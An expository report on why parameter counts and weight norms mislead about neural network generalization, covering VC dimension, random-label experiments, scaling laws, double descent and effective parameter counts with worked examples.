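# Effective and representational complexity of neural networks: why parameter counts and weight norms mislead about generalization

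## What a network could compute and what it does compute

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and produces scores for the possible answers. A network's "complexity" can mean two different things. Representational capacity is the range of functions that the network's design could compute under some setting of its weights. Effective complexity is how complicated a function the trained network computes on the data it receives. Both are relevant to how well a trained network will do on examples it wasn't trained on. The traditional measures used to predict this are the number of weights and their size, but they often mislead, partly because neither measures the function itself.

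### Networks, training and the generalization gap

Most of the theory concerns networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, and each of the layer's units then applies a simple nonlinear function to one of the results. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: φ(z) = max(0, z). A network with three layers computes

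f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices. (Practical networks also add a constant at each unit, the bias, which counts as one more weight.) The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the way they connect, stays fixed from start to finish. Only the weights change.

Training starts from random weights and nearly always uses some form of stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a few labelled examples at a time, computes a loss that is large when the network gives the right answer a low score, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

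Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions for this situation. A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Its training error is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong, when the fresh example comes from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute the true error directly, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, on examples that they kept out of training. The generalization gap is then

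gap = error on new data − error on the training data.

A network that classifies all its training images correctly and 8 percent of the test images wrongly has a gap of 8 points between training and test error. A network that labels every image "cat" is wrong on about 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images in both sets, so its gap is close to zero. A small gap therefore means only that the training error is a fair guide to the error on new data, which may still be large. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) splits the error on new data into parts. Approximation concerns whether the architecture can express a good function, optimization concerns whether training finds a function that fits the sample, and generalization concerns whether that fit carries over to new data.

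### A set of functions, a list of weights, one function

Someone who calls a network complex may mean any of three things: the set of functions its architecture can express, the weights that training produced, or the function those weights compute. The set includes the function computed by every possible setting of the weights, so it is fixed before training. The trained weights form a vector with one entry per weight, whose length can be measured. Different weight vectors can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the vector but not the function. A number computed from the weights can therefore change while the network's behaviour stays the same.

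*Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2021) gives an example of the difference between what a network could compute and what it does compute. A ReLU network of any size can have weights that keep every unit in its linear range, z > 0, for every valid input. In that range max(0, z) returns z, so φ drops out of the formula, leaving W₃W₂W₁x. The product of the three matrices is a single matrix, so the network is a linear model.

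A toy example is the single-unit network f(x) = φ(x + 10) − 10, which equals x exactly on inputs between −1 and 1. Its bend at x = −10 is far from any valid input, so it adds nothing to the effective complexity. At a realistic scale, a linear model that maps a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers to ten outputs needs 30,730 weights, including biases. A layered ReLU network with a hundred million weights computes a function no more complex than that linear model's as long as its units stay in their linear range.

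The network in the example still has enormous capacity. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units makes the network a particular linear map. Szymanski and colleagues note that K units allow at most 2ᴷ patterns. With 100 units, the limit is about 10³⁰ linear maps, of which the example network uses one.

The function a network computes can accidentally become very simple during training, even though the number of weights stays the same. Szymanski and colleagues trained VGG16, an image network with about 33.6 million weights in their version, on CIFAR-10. Some time after the ninety-first pass through the data, the optimizer became unstable, their measure of the function's complexity dropped to zero, and the network lost its ability to generalize. They suspect that the units had become stuck in a state that no input could change. Low complexity therefore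 does not guarantee good generalization.

*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A model whose parameters are all zero outputs a constant, however rich the model is. In this case, tiny weights force a simple function. But a simple function doesn't require small weights, since the toy network above computes a straight line even though it contains two constants of size 10.

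The same distinction applies to models other than neural networks. The 2021 survey by Hu, Chu and colleagues, *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, uses the quadratic family ax² + bx + c, which includes the straight line x + 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example in which the fitting procedure selects the simple function. When the data lie on a line, many high-order polynomials pass through every point, and most of them oscillate between the points. Adding a penalty on the coefficients that grows with their order makes the fit a straight line, because the line matches the data with the smallest penalty. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial penalized in this way with a plain quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, on three regression problems of varying difficulty and with varying amounts of data. The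 penalized polynomial matched or beat the better of the other two in every case. Its large capacity did no harm because the penalty limited its curvature to what the data required.

Wilson wrote that penalty down explicitly. Gradient descent on a neural network has no such formula, and it is harder to determine whether it has a comparable preference. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether deep networks minimize some precise notion of complexity among the functions with low loss and, if so, whether that complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of a circuit, the norm of the weights or something else.

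### The same distinction under other names

The literature has no settled vocabulary here. Hu and colleagues call the two sides "expressive capacity" and "effective model complexity", and connect them by a formula. If H is the set of functions an architecture can express, and h is one function in it, then

capacity of H = sup { complexity of h : h in H },

where "sup" is the least upper bound, in effect the complexity of the most complicated member. That is a handy picture, but it is not quite what learning theory measures. Imagine a set that contains one wildly jagged function and nothing else. The formula gives it a high capacity. Yet training has no choice to make in such a set, so it cannot tailor the function to the accidents of the sample, and the training error is a fair estimate of the true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point: one can build a small class entirely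 out of complicated functions, and the classical guarantees apply to it unchanged. What counts in those guarantees is how many different ways the class can label a set of examples. Capacity is better understood as variety than as a peak.

Hu and colleagues coined the term "high-capacity low-reality phenomenon" for the finding that effective complexity may be far below what the architecture allows. They cite two lines of evidence. Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to imitate the outputs of deep ones and reached the same accuracy, sometimes with no more parameters, so a shallow network could evidently represent the function the deep one had learned. The same shallow networks could not reach that accuracy when trained on the original labels. Hanin and Rolnick counted linear regions, the patches of input space on which a ReLU network is a single linear map. They showed that for networks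 with one input and one output, the average number of regions grows in proportion to the number of units, whereas the theoretical maximum grows exponentially. The proof assumes random weights of the kind used to start training, so it describes typical weights but does not establish how training changes the number of regions.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says that the effective complexity of trained networks "seems to be much smaller" than the worst case over the class. It treats when and why large networks generalize as an open question.

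*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction differently. It uses "representational capacity" for the set of functions an architecture can express, and "effective capacity" for the set of functions a given training procedure can return when run on at least one dataset. Effective capacity depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training, but it is still a set of functions and does not identify which one a particular run produced. Telgarsky considers the same set as a possible object for theory, alongside the set of all networks with weight norms below some bound. The set of reachable functions is closest to practice, but theorists understand it only very near the start of training and very late in it.

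Allerbo and Schön use "model complexity" for an upper limit on "function complexity". For models with fixed building blocks, such as polynomial regression, these terms correspond roughly to capacity and effective complexity. The correspondence fails for neural networks because Allerbo and Schön's measure of model complexity depends on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights, and this sensitivity changes during training. An architecture's "model complexity" therefore changes too, even though the set of functions it can express stays the same.

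Even Hu and colleagues do not keep strictly to the division in their survey. They define effective complexity for a network with fixed parameters, but they also include a measure from Nakkiran and colleagues, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. That number is a property of the procedure and the data source, not of any single trained network.

In this report, representational capacity means the range of functions an architecture could compute under some setting of its weights, and effective complexity means the complexity of one trained network's function on the data it receives. Neither term covers quantities that depend on which functions a training procedure can reach, so those are described individually. Effective complexity can still be measured in more than one way. A function that has a short description in one encoding may have a long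 one in another, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, so every claim that a network's function is "simple" needs a stated measure.

### What a complexity measure is for

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained model and its training data, meant to rise with the generalization gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, add that it may not use a validation set, which would let one measure the gap directly.

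Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, described how a good complexity measure should behave. It should be lower for networks trained on true labels than for networks trained on random ones. It should fall as width grows in cases where wider networks generalize better. Among networks that all fit their training data perfectly, it should be lower for the ones that do better on new data. The number of weights fails this last requirement because it is the same for every network of a given architecture.

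People use such measures for three purposes, which are often confused. One is to guarantee a limit on error. A generalization bound is a theorem that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the measure. Neyshabur and colleagues explain how a measure of a single network can support such a theorem. They consider the set of all networks that score no higher than the given one. If this set has low capacity, the guarantee covers every network in it, including the given one. A bound can be correct but vacuous, meaning that it permits an error above 100 percent. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were vacuous for deep learning as practised.

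A complexity measure can also be used to rank trained networks by their generalization gap. This requires only a correlation between the measure and the gap across many networks, not a theorem, but correlations can mislead. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who varies only the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and sees the measure and the gap rise together. The change in batch size may have caused both increases, with no direct link between the measure and the gap.

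A complexity measure can also be used as a penalty in training, added to the loss so that the optimizer keeps the measure low. Weight decay, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, is a familiar example. If adding the penalty doesn't improve generalization, the result is hard to interpret. The penalty may have made the loss harder to minimize, so that the measure never fell as intended. Or gradient descent may already have been keeping the measure low, making the penalty redundant, and researchers can't turn off that tendency to make a clean comparison.

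A measure can rank networks well by how they generalize and still fail to guarantee generalization. Sharpness, the rise in training loss when the weights are perturbed, was among the best measures for ranking in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, but Neyshabur and colleagues had shown that it gives no guarantee by itself and must be combined with the size of the weights. A measure that gives a good guarantee can also rank networks poorly. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the tightest bound then available, which is based on how far the network can be compressed, and found that it did not track generalization. They also computed one of the best-regarded measures for a single architecture trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. Its values were nearly identical across the three datasets, although the test errors clearly differed.

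The measure that Szymanski and colleagues proposed rises with test error among networks of the same architecture, so it seems a natural thing to penalize. They had not tried this, and wrote that they did not know whether the computation would be practical or whether it would improve on existing penalties.

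## Counting parameters

The number of weights is the easiest complexity measure to compute, since it requires neither data nor training. The classical case for it rests on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures representational capacity as the largest number of examples that a set of functions can label in every possible way. The VC dimension equals the number of parameters in linear models, but it can be much larger in neural networks, and the resulting guarantee is too weak to explain why they generalize.

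### Shattering

There are 2ᵐ ways to label m inputs when each label is either plus or minus. A set of functions "shatters" the inputs if, for every labelling, some function in the set produces it. The set's VC dimension is the size of the largest collection of inputs it shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one.

Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with straight lines in a plane. Each line labels the points on one side plus and the points on the other side minus. Three points that form a triangle can be labelled in eight ways, and for each way there is a line that produces it. No set of four points has a line for every labelling. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line can label one diagonal pair plus and the other minus. The VC dimension is therefore 3, which is also the number of parameters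 in the equation of a line, α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + b = 0. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general result that linear classifiers on d input numbers have VC dimension d + 1, which is again their number of parameters.

The guarantee has a simple form. Let V be the VC dimension, n the number of training examples and δ a small probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set satisfies

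gap ≤ C √((V + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that this holds whatever the source of the data, as long as the examples are independent draws from it.

The formula comes from counting the functions that training could choose. For one function chosen in advance, the training error is an average over n independent examples, so it approaches the true error as n grows. But training chooses its function after seeing the examples, so the guarantee must cover every function it might have chosen. Functions that label the n examples identically count as one. *Deep learning* (2021) gives the count Π(n) of distinct labellings, which can be as high as 2ⁿ when n is at most V and is at most (en/V)ⱽ for larger n, where e ≈ 2.718. The bound on the gap between training and true error is of order √(log Π(n) / n). While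 n is below V, log Π(n) can grow in proportion to n, and then the bound doesn't shrink. Once n is well above V, log Π(n) grows much more slowly than n, so the bound falls towards zero.

Conversely, for any learning method that picks a function from the set, some source of data makes its error exceed the best available by an amount of order √(V/n). Improving this rate requires assumptions about the data.

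### The bound for ReLU networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled how large V can be for ReLU networks, almost exactly. For networks with W weights and L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between

c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W,

with c and C constants. The two limits have the same order unless the number of layers is nearly as large as the number of weights.

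A network can therefore shatter more examples than it has weights. The proof of the lower bound constructs such a network by packing many labels into a single weight. For instance, if four examples have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, one weight can store them as the binary fraction 0.1011. The first layer selects the weight that holds the label for the current input, and the later layers strip off its digits until they reach the right one. More layers can extract more digits, which is why depth multiplies the VC dimension.

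Now put in the numbers of a real network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a small version of Inception, an image network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It had 1,649,402 weights. (The VC dimension is defined for two labels, so imagine the network sorting the images into animals and vehicles.) Suppose that V were only as large as W. Then

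√(V/n) = √(1,649,402 / 50,000) ≈ 5.7,

a limit of about 570 percentage points on a gap that cannot exceed 100. With the full expression W L log W and an assumed depth of ten layers, the result is about 69, or 6,900 points. The constants would change these figures, but not in a way that rescues the bound. Even with V = W and C = 1, a guaranteed gap of 10 points would take about 165 million images.

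*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports the same calculation for a true two-class problem, telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. Across six networks, the best known upper limits on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million, but the test errors were all between 1.3 and 1.8 percent. The network with a limit of 187 million had a test error of 1.5 percent, and the two with a limit of 26 million had test errors of 1.5 and 1.8 percent. The paper calls the resulting generalization bounds vacuous "by several orders of magnitude".

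A sharper estimate of V wouldn't help, because V grows at least in proportion to W. The bound is weak because it must hold for every possible source of data. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the worst source can differ with sample size. The bound therefore traces an envelope over many learning curves, and the curve for any actual dataset may have a very different shape.

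### The same networks on random labels

Researchers had known for years that networks with more weights than examples could generalize. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, then trained standard networks on it. The new labels were unrelated to the images but stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorize them.

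The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results, in percent, for networks trained without explicit regularization (measures meant to limit overfitting, such as weight decay and random cropping of the images). All five networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
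|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

(Batch normalization is a step that rescales the values inside a network during training.)

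The networks fitted the random labels easily. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate and other settings unchanged, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of random noise, and did so faster than real images with random labels. When only some of the labels were randomized, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the share of random labels grew. So a network could learn the remaining regularity while also memorizing the randomly labeled examples.

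On ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of random labels. Explicit regularization didn't reliably prevent this. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), the network still fitted 91.2 percent, although weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10. Regularization also wasn't essential for good results on true labels. Removing weight decay from the Inception network in the first row changed its test accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

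### Why about 2n weights are enough

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorizing a sample takes surprisingly few weights. For any n distinct points with d numbers each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs. It computes

c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), for j = 1 to n,

where a is a list of d weights shared by all the units, and each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ.

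The construction starts by choosing a so that a·x takes a different value at every training point. Sorted, these values are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The construction then places one threshold just before each value, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on. The first point switches on only the first unit, the second only the first two, and the nth all n. We can therefore choose w₁ to get the first output right, then w₂ to correct the second without changing the first, and continue through wₙ.

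For example, suppose the three points are at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The same steps would give weights for any other three outputs.

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem concerns only what a network can represent, not whether training would find these weights. The random-label experiments show that training can fit random labels for the architectures in the table.

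### What the random-label experiments rule out

Measures that depend only on the architecture, such as the number of weights, the depth and the VC dimension, have the same value whether a network is trained on true labels or random ones. Yet Inception's gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A guarantee that uses only the architecture and the sample size, and holds for every source of data, must also hold for random labels. It therefore has to allow a gap of about 90 points, so it cannot show that the gap is only 14 points with true labels.

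The argument also applies to measures that depend on the images or the training settings, because these were the same in both cases too. Rademacher complexity, a common refinement of the VC dimension, takes the actual inputs into account. It is the average agreement between random plus-or-minus labels and whichever function in the set fits them best, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Since the networks fit random labels almost perfectly, Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1, which gives no useful bound. They raise the same objection to uniform stability because it ignores the labels when limiting how much a training algorithm's result can change if one example is replaced.

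These results don't contradict the VC theorem, since a gap of 90 points is well within a limit of 570. They also don't rule out measures that use the labels or the trained weights, such as the norm of the weights or the length of a compressed description of the network. By themselves, they don't show that counting weights is useless for comparing networks trained on the same true labels, though the table suggests it is a poor guide. The three-layer fully connected network has the most weights and a test accuracy of 52 percent, while Inception, with 5 percent fewer weights, reaches 86 percent.

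### One parameter and infinite capacity

A parameter count can also greatly understate complexity. The class of functions that label a number x by the sign of sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite.

To see why, take the points 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Setting a = 5π gives them the labels plus, minus, plus, because sin(5π/2) and sin(5π/8) are positive and sin(5π/4) is negative. Setting a = 3π gives minus, plus, plus. In general, if a/2π is a whole number plus one half, the last binary digit of the whole number decides the label of 1/2, the digit before it decides the label of 1/4, and so on. Any list of labels corresponds to some whole number, so the functions shatter any number of such points. This is the same trick as storing labels in the digits of a network's weight. It needs unlimited precision. If a computer stores a in 32 bits, there are at most 2³² functions,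 which cannot shatter more than 32 points.

Parameter counts can also overestimate a network's capacity. A deep network without nonlinear activations computes only linear functions, so its VC dimension with d inputs is at most d + 1, even if it has a billion weights.

Vapnik took Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, to favour the fewest free parameters. He found no support for that in the theory and called it "misleading". One could instead conclude from the sine example that the VC dimension is a poor measure of simplicity, since a family with a single parameter looks very simple. Sterkenburg answers that the sine family is complex in the sense relevant to learning, because it can fit almost any data. This seems right, but it means that simplicity is a property of the whole set of functions, and we can't judge it by counting the symbols in the set's formula.

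The VC dimension can also mislead, because a change to the ReLU too small to see on a graph can raise it from a small constant to infinity. *Deep learning* shows this with a two-layer network that has one adjustable weight w and replaces the ReLU with max(0, x + α sin x), where α can be arbitrarily small. The linear parts of the two units cancel, so the network classifies x by the sign of 2α sin(wx). Training may never exploit these tiny oscillations, in which case the VC dimension includes capacity that is irrelevant in practice.

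### Where size does predict test loss

The strongest evidence in favour of parameter counts comes from language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data, the loss on new text falls as a power of the number of parameters N. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the relation as roughly loss ∝ N^(−0.076). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and that halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can forecast the loss of a very expensive model by training small ones.

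Hoffmann and colleagues refined this in 2022 into what became known as the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the terms. E is the unpredictability of language itself, A/N^α is the cost of a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the cost of too little data.

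Under this law, more parameters always lower the loss for a given amount of data. Capacity theory suggests the reverse, since a larger W loosens the bound. Szymanski and colleagues note that, by the W L log W estimate, bigger and deeper networks should be less likely to generalize well, while practice shows the opposite. The bound and the scaling law do not contradict each other, because the bound is an upper limit on the gap, whereas the scaling law describes the loss on new text, and its term in N is an approximation error in Telgarsky's sense. If a model sees each token only once, every training batch is new text when it arrives, so there is hardly any gap to bound. Scaling laws therefore support using parameter counts to predict test loss, whereas the VC dimension was meant to bound the gap.

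Even for that purpose, parameter counts are useful only when the training recipe is fixed. To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using as much computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better because it was trained on four times as much data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which capacity limits a model that is too small for its data, while training doesn't make good use of some parameters in a model that is too large.

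In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show how much scaling laws depend on tuning the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that the experimenter chooses. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size. With 4 configurations, no law was visible. The law was clear with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models were the most sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 percent of configurations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. It made little difference which parameters they counted. Researchers disagree on whether to include, for example, the table that turns tokens into numbers, but all six ways of counting gave a reasonable law.

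Repeated data brings back some of the classical worry. Good text is scarce, so developers often train on the same text several times. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes through the data, and found that larger models overfitted faster. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds a penalty of

P · R · N/U,

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes and P is a fitted constant. The ratio N/U, parameters per unique token, resembles the V/n of the VC bound. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers a reason why the benefit of size depends on unique data. If a model acquires separate skills, starting with the most frequently useful, then both its size and the variety of its text limit how many it can learn, and rereading the same text doesn't supply the rare ones.

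The penalty also depends on weight decay, however. When Lovelace and colleagues made weight decay ten times stronger than usual, P fell by about 70 percent, with N and U unchanged. A large model can still be the best choice despite the penalty. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the optimum under their law was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, which is more than four parameters for every unique token. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, the optimum was 700 million parameters and 10 passes. When they trained both models, the larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better).

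## Double descent and the effective number of parameters

As a model gains parameters, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. Where this occurs, we can't tell which of two models will do better from their parameter counts alone. One response is that the parameter count is the wrong quantity to plot, because models past the peak effectively use fewer parameters than they contain. To test this, we need a way to count the parameters a model effectively uses, and the available methods sometimes give different counts.

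### The shape of the curve

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the pattern "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their clearest example is a two-layer network whose first layer computes N fixed random features of an image, so training adjusts only the output layer. They fitted this network to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST by least squares, which minimizes the squared difference between outputs and labels, and gradually increased N.

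While N was far below 10,000, the training error was close to the test error, and extra features at first lowered both. As N approached 10,000, the network had to put large weights on features that were barely present in the data to fit the last few examples, and the test error rose. At N = 10,000, the interpolation threshold, the network fitted every example exactly but was useless as a classifier. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues chose the one with the smallest norm. The test error then fell steeply, to below its lowest value before the peak.

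A model with one weight and one training example shows how this can happen. Suppose the example has input 0.1 and label y. The model βx fits it with β = 10y. At a new input of 1 it predicts 10y, so an error of 0.1 in the label becomes an error of 1 in the prediction. Now add a second feature that equals 1 at both inputs. Many pairs of weights fit the example, and the pair with the smallest norm is 0.1y/1.01 and y/1.01. At the new input, this larger model predicts 1.1y/1.01, or about 1.09y. The same label error therefore shifts the prediction by only about 0.11, even though the larger model also fits the training example exactly.

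Belkin and colleagues explain the second descent in similar terms. A larger set of functions contains more that fit the data, including smoother ones, and a procedure that selects for small norms can find them. They fitted ten points on a line with 40 random ReLU features and then with 4,000. The larger model had more representational capacity but produced a simpler function, with a visibly smoother curve and a (rescaled) weight norm of 159 instead of 695.

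They found a similar curve for ordinary two-layer networks, in which training adjusts every weight. The threshold was near n·K parameters for n examples and K classes. With 4,000 images of digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

### Label noise, training time and extra data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in modern networks. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, varying the width of the layers up to the standard size. In their main example, each training image had a 15 percent chance of receiving a random wrong label, which stayed the same throughout training. Test error peaked at about the width where the network could first fit nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, then fell as the width increased further.

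Label noise had a large effect on the peak in test error. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the test error levelled off near the threshold, and a peak developed only as noise was added. But peaks also appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in translation models.

They suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data, and that forcing it to fit wrong labels distorts the function everywhere. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and stochastic gradient descent finds one that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new images. Clean labels can cause a similar problem if the network can't represent the true pattern exactly, because the mismatch then acts like noise. Theorists have justified this explanation for linear models. For deep networks, Nakkiran and colleagues offer it as an intuition, supported by their finding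 that averaging several networks helps most near the threshold.

The peak moved towards larger models when the training set was made harder to fit, for example by label noise, extra examples or data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). More data could therefore make a model worse. Some sizes of translation model had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000, because the larger sample had moved the peak to those sizes.

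Double descent can also occur with a fixed number of parameters. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained a large ResNet18 with 20 percent label noise, its test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again with further training. The test error of a medium-sized network, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, fell and then rose but did not fall again, so that network did best when training stopped early.

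The peak is often absent in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that early stopping should prevent it, and notes that the peak generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models or of vision transformers, a type of image network. This fits with the smooth scaling laws for language models. A model trained on each token only once cannot fit its training data exactly, so it doesn't reach the threshold where the peak would occur.

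### Effective model complexity

To cover all these cases with one quantity, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure T, the largest sample that it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max { n : average training error of T on n examples ≤ ε }.

The average is over random samples of size n from the data source, and they set the small tolerance ε to 0.1. They conjecture that when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, any change that raises EMC will lower the test error. When EMC is close to the number of examples, raising it may help or hurt.

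Effective model complexity (EMC) is a property of the training procedure because an architecture alone doesn't determine what training will fit. A wide ResNet18 may fit only a small sample after one pass through the data, but it can fit all of CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes. Its number of weights and its VC dimension stay the same, while the procedure's EMC rises past the size of the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues use this rise to explain double descent over training time. EMC also depends on the data source. Noisy labels lower the EMC of the same procedure because they are harder to fit than clean ones.

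Nakkiran and colleagues have no principled way to choose ε in their conjecture, and they don't specify how far EMC must be from the sample size to count as "sufficiently" smaller or larger. Without that, it's hard to say in advance which models are in the range where extra size may hurt. Measuring EMC also requires retraining on larger and larger samples until the procedure fails to fit them, which Allerbo and Schön say is often impossible in practice, especially for very large models.

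### Counting parameters in ridge regression

Statisticians have an older way to measure complexity, which counts the independent directions in which a fitted model responds to its data. It is easiest to derive for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n examples and one column for each of p features, and let y be the list of labels. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimize

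‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, so the fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The i-th diagonal entry of H is the amount by which the fitted value for example i changes when that example's label changes by one unit. An entry of 1 means the fitted value changes by as much as the label, and an entry of 0 means it doesn't change. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these entries.

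This sum has a simple formula. The singular value decomposition splits X into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation. Let s₁, s₂, … be the squares of the stretch factors (the singular values). Along direction i, H multiplies the labels by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ). Rotations don't affect the sum of the diagonal entries, so

effective number of parameters = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ).

Suppose a model has four parameters, with s equal to 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and λ = 1. The terms s/(s + λ) are 0.990, 0.909, 0.500 and 0.091, and their sum is about 2.49. The data determine the first direction almost completely, while the penalty shrinks the last close to zero. With λ = 0, every term is 1 and the total is 4, the ordinary parameter count. With λ = 10, the total is 1.51. A fifth direction with s = 0.001 would add 1 to the ordinary count but, at λ = 1, only about 0.001 to the effective count.

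### From ridge regression to neural networks

A neural network has no fixed matrix X, but one can use the curvature of its training loss instead. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature along perpendicular directions. In linear regression (with the squared error halved), the Hessian is XᵀX, and its eigenvalues are the s values above. In 1991 Moody proposed that an effective parameter count of this kind could help choose between network architectures, and in 1992 MacKay used one for Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to different settings of the weights.

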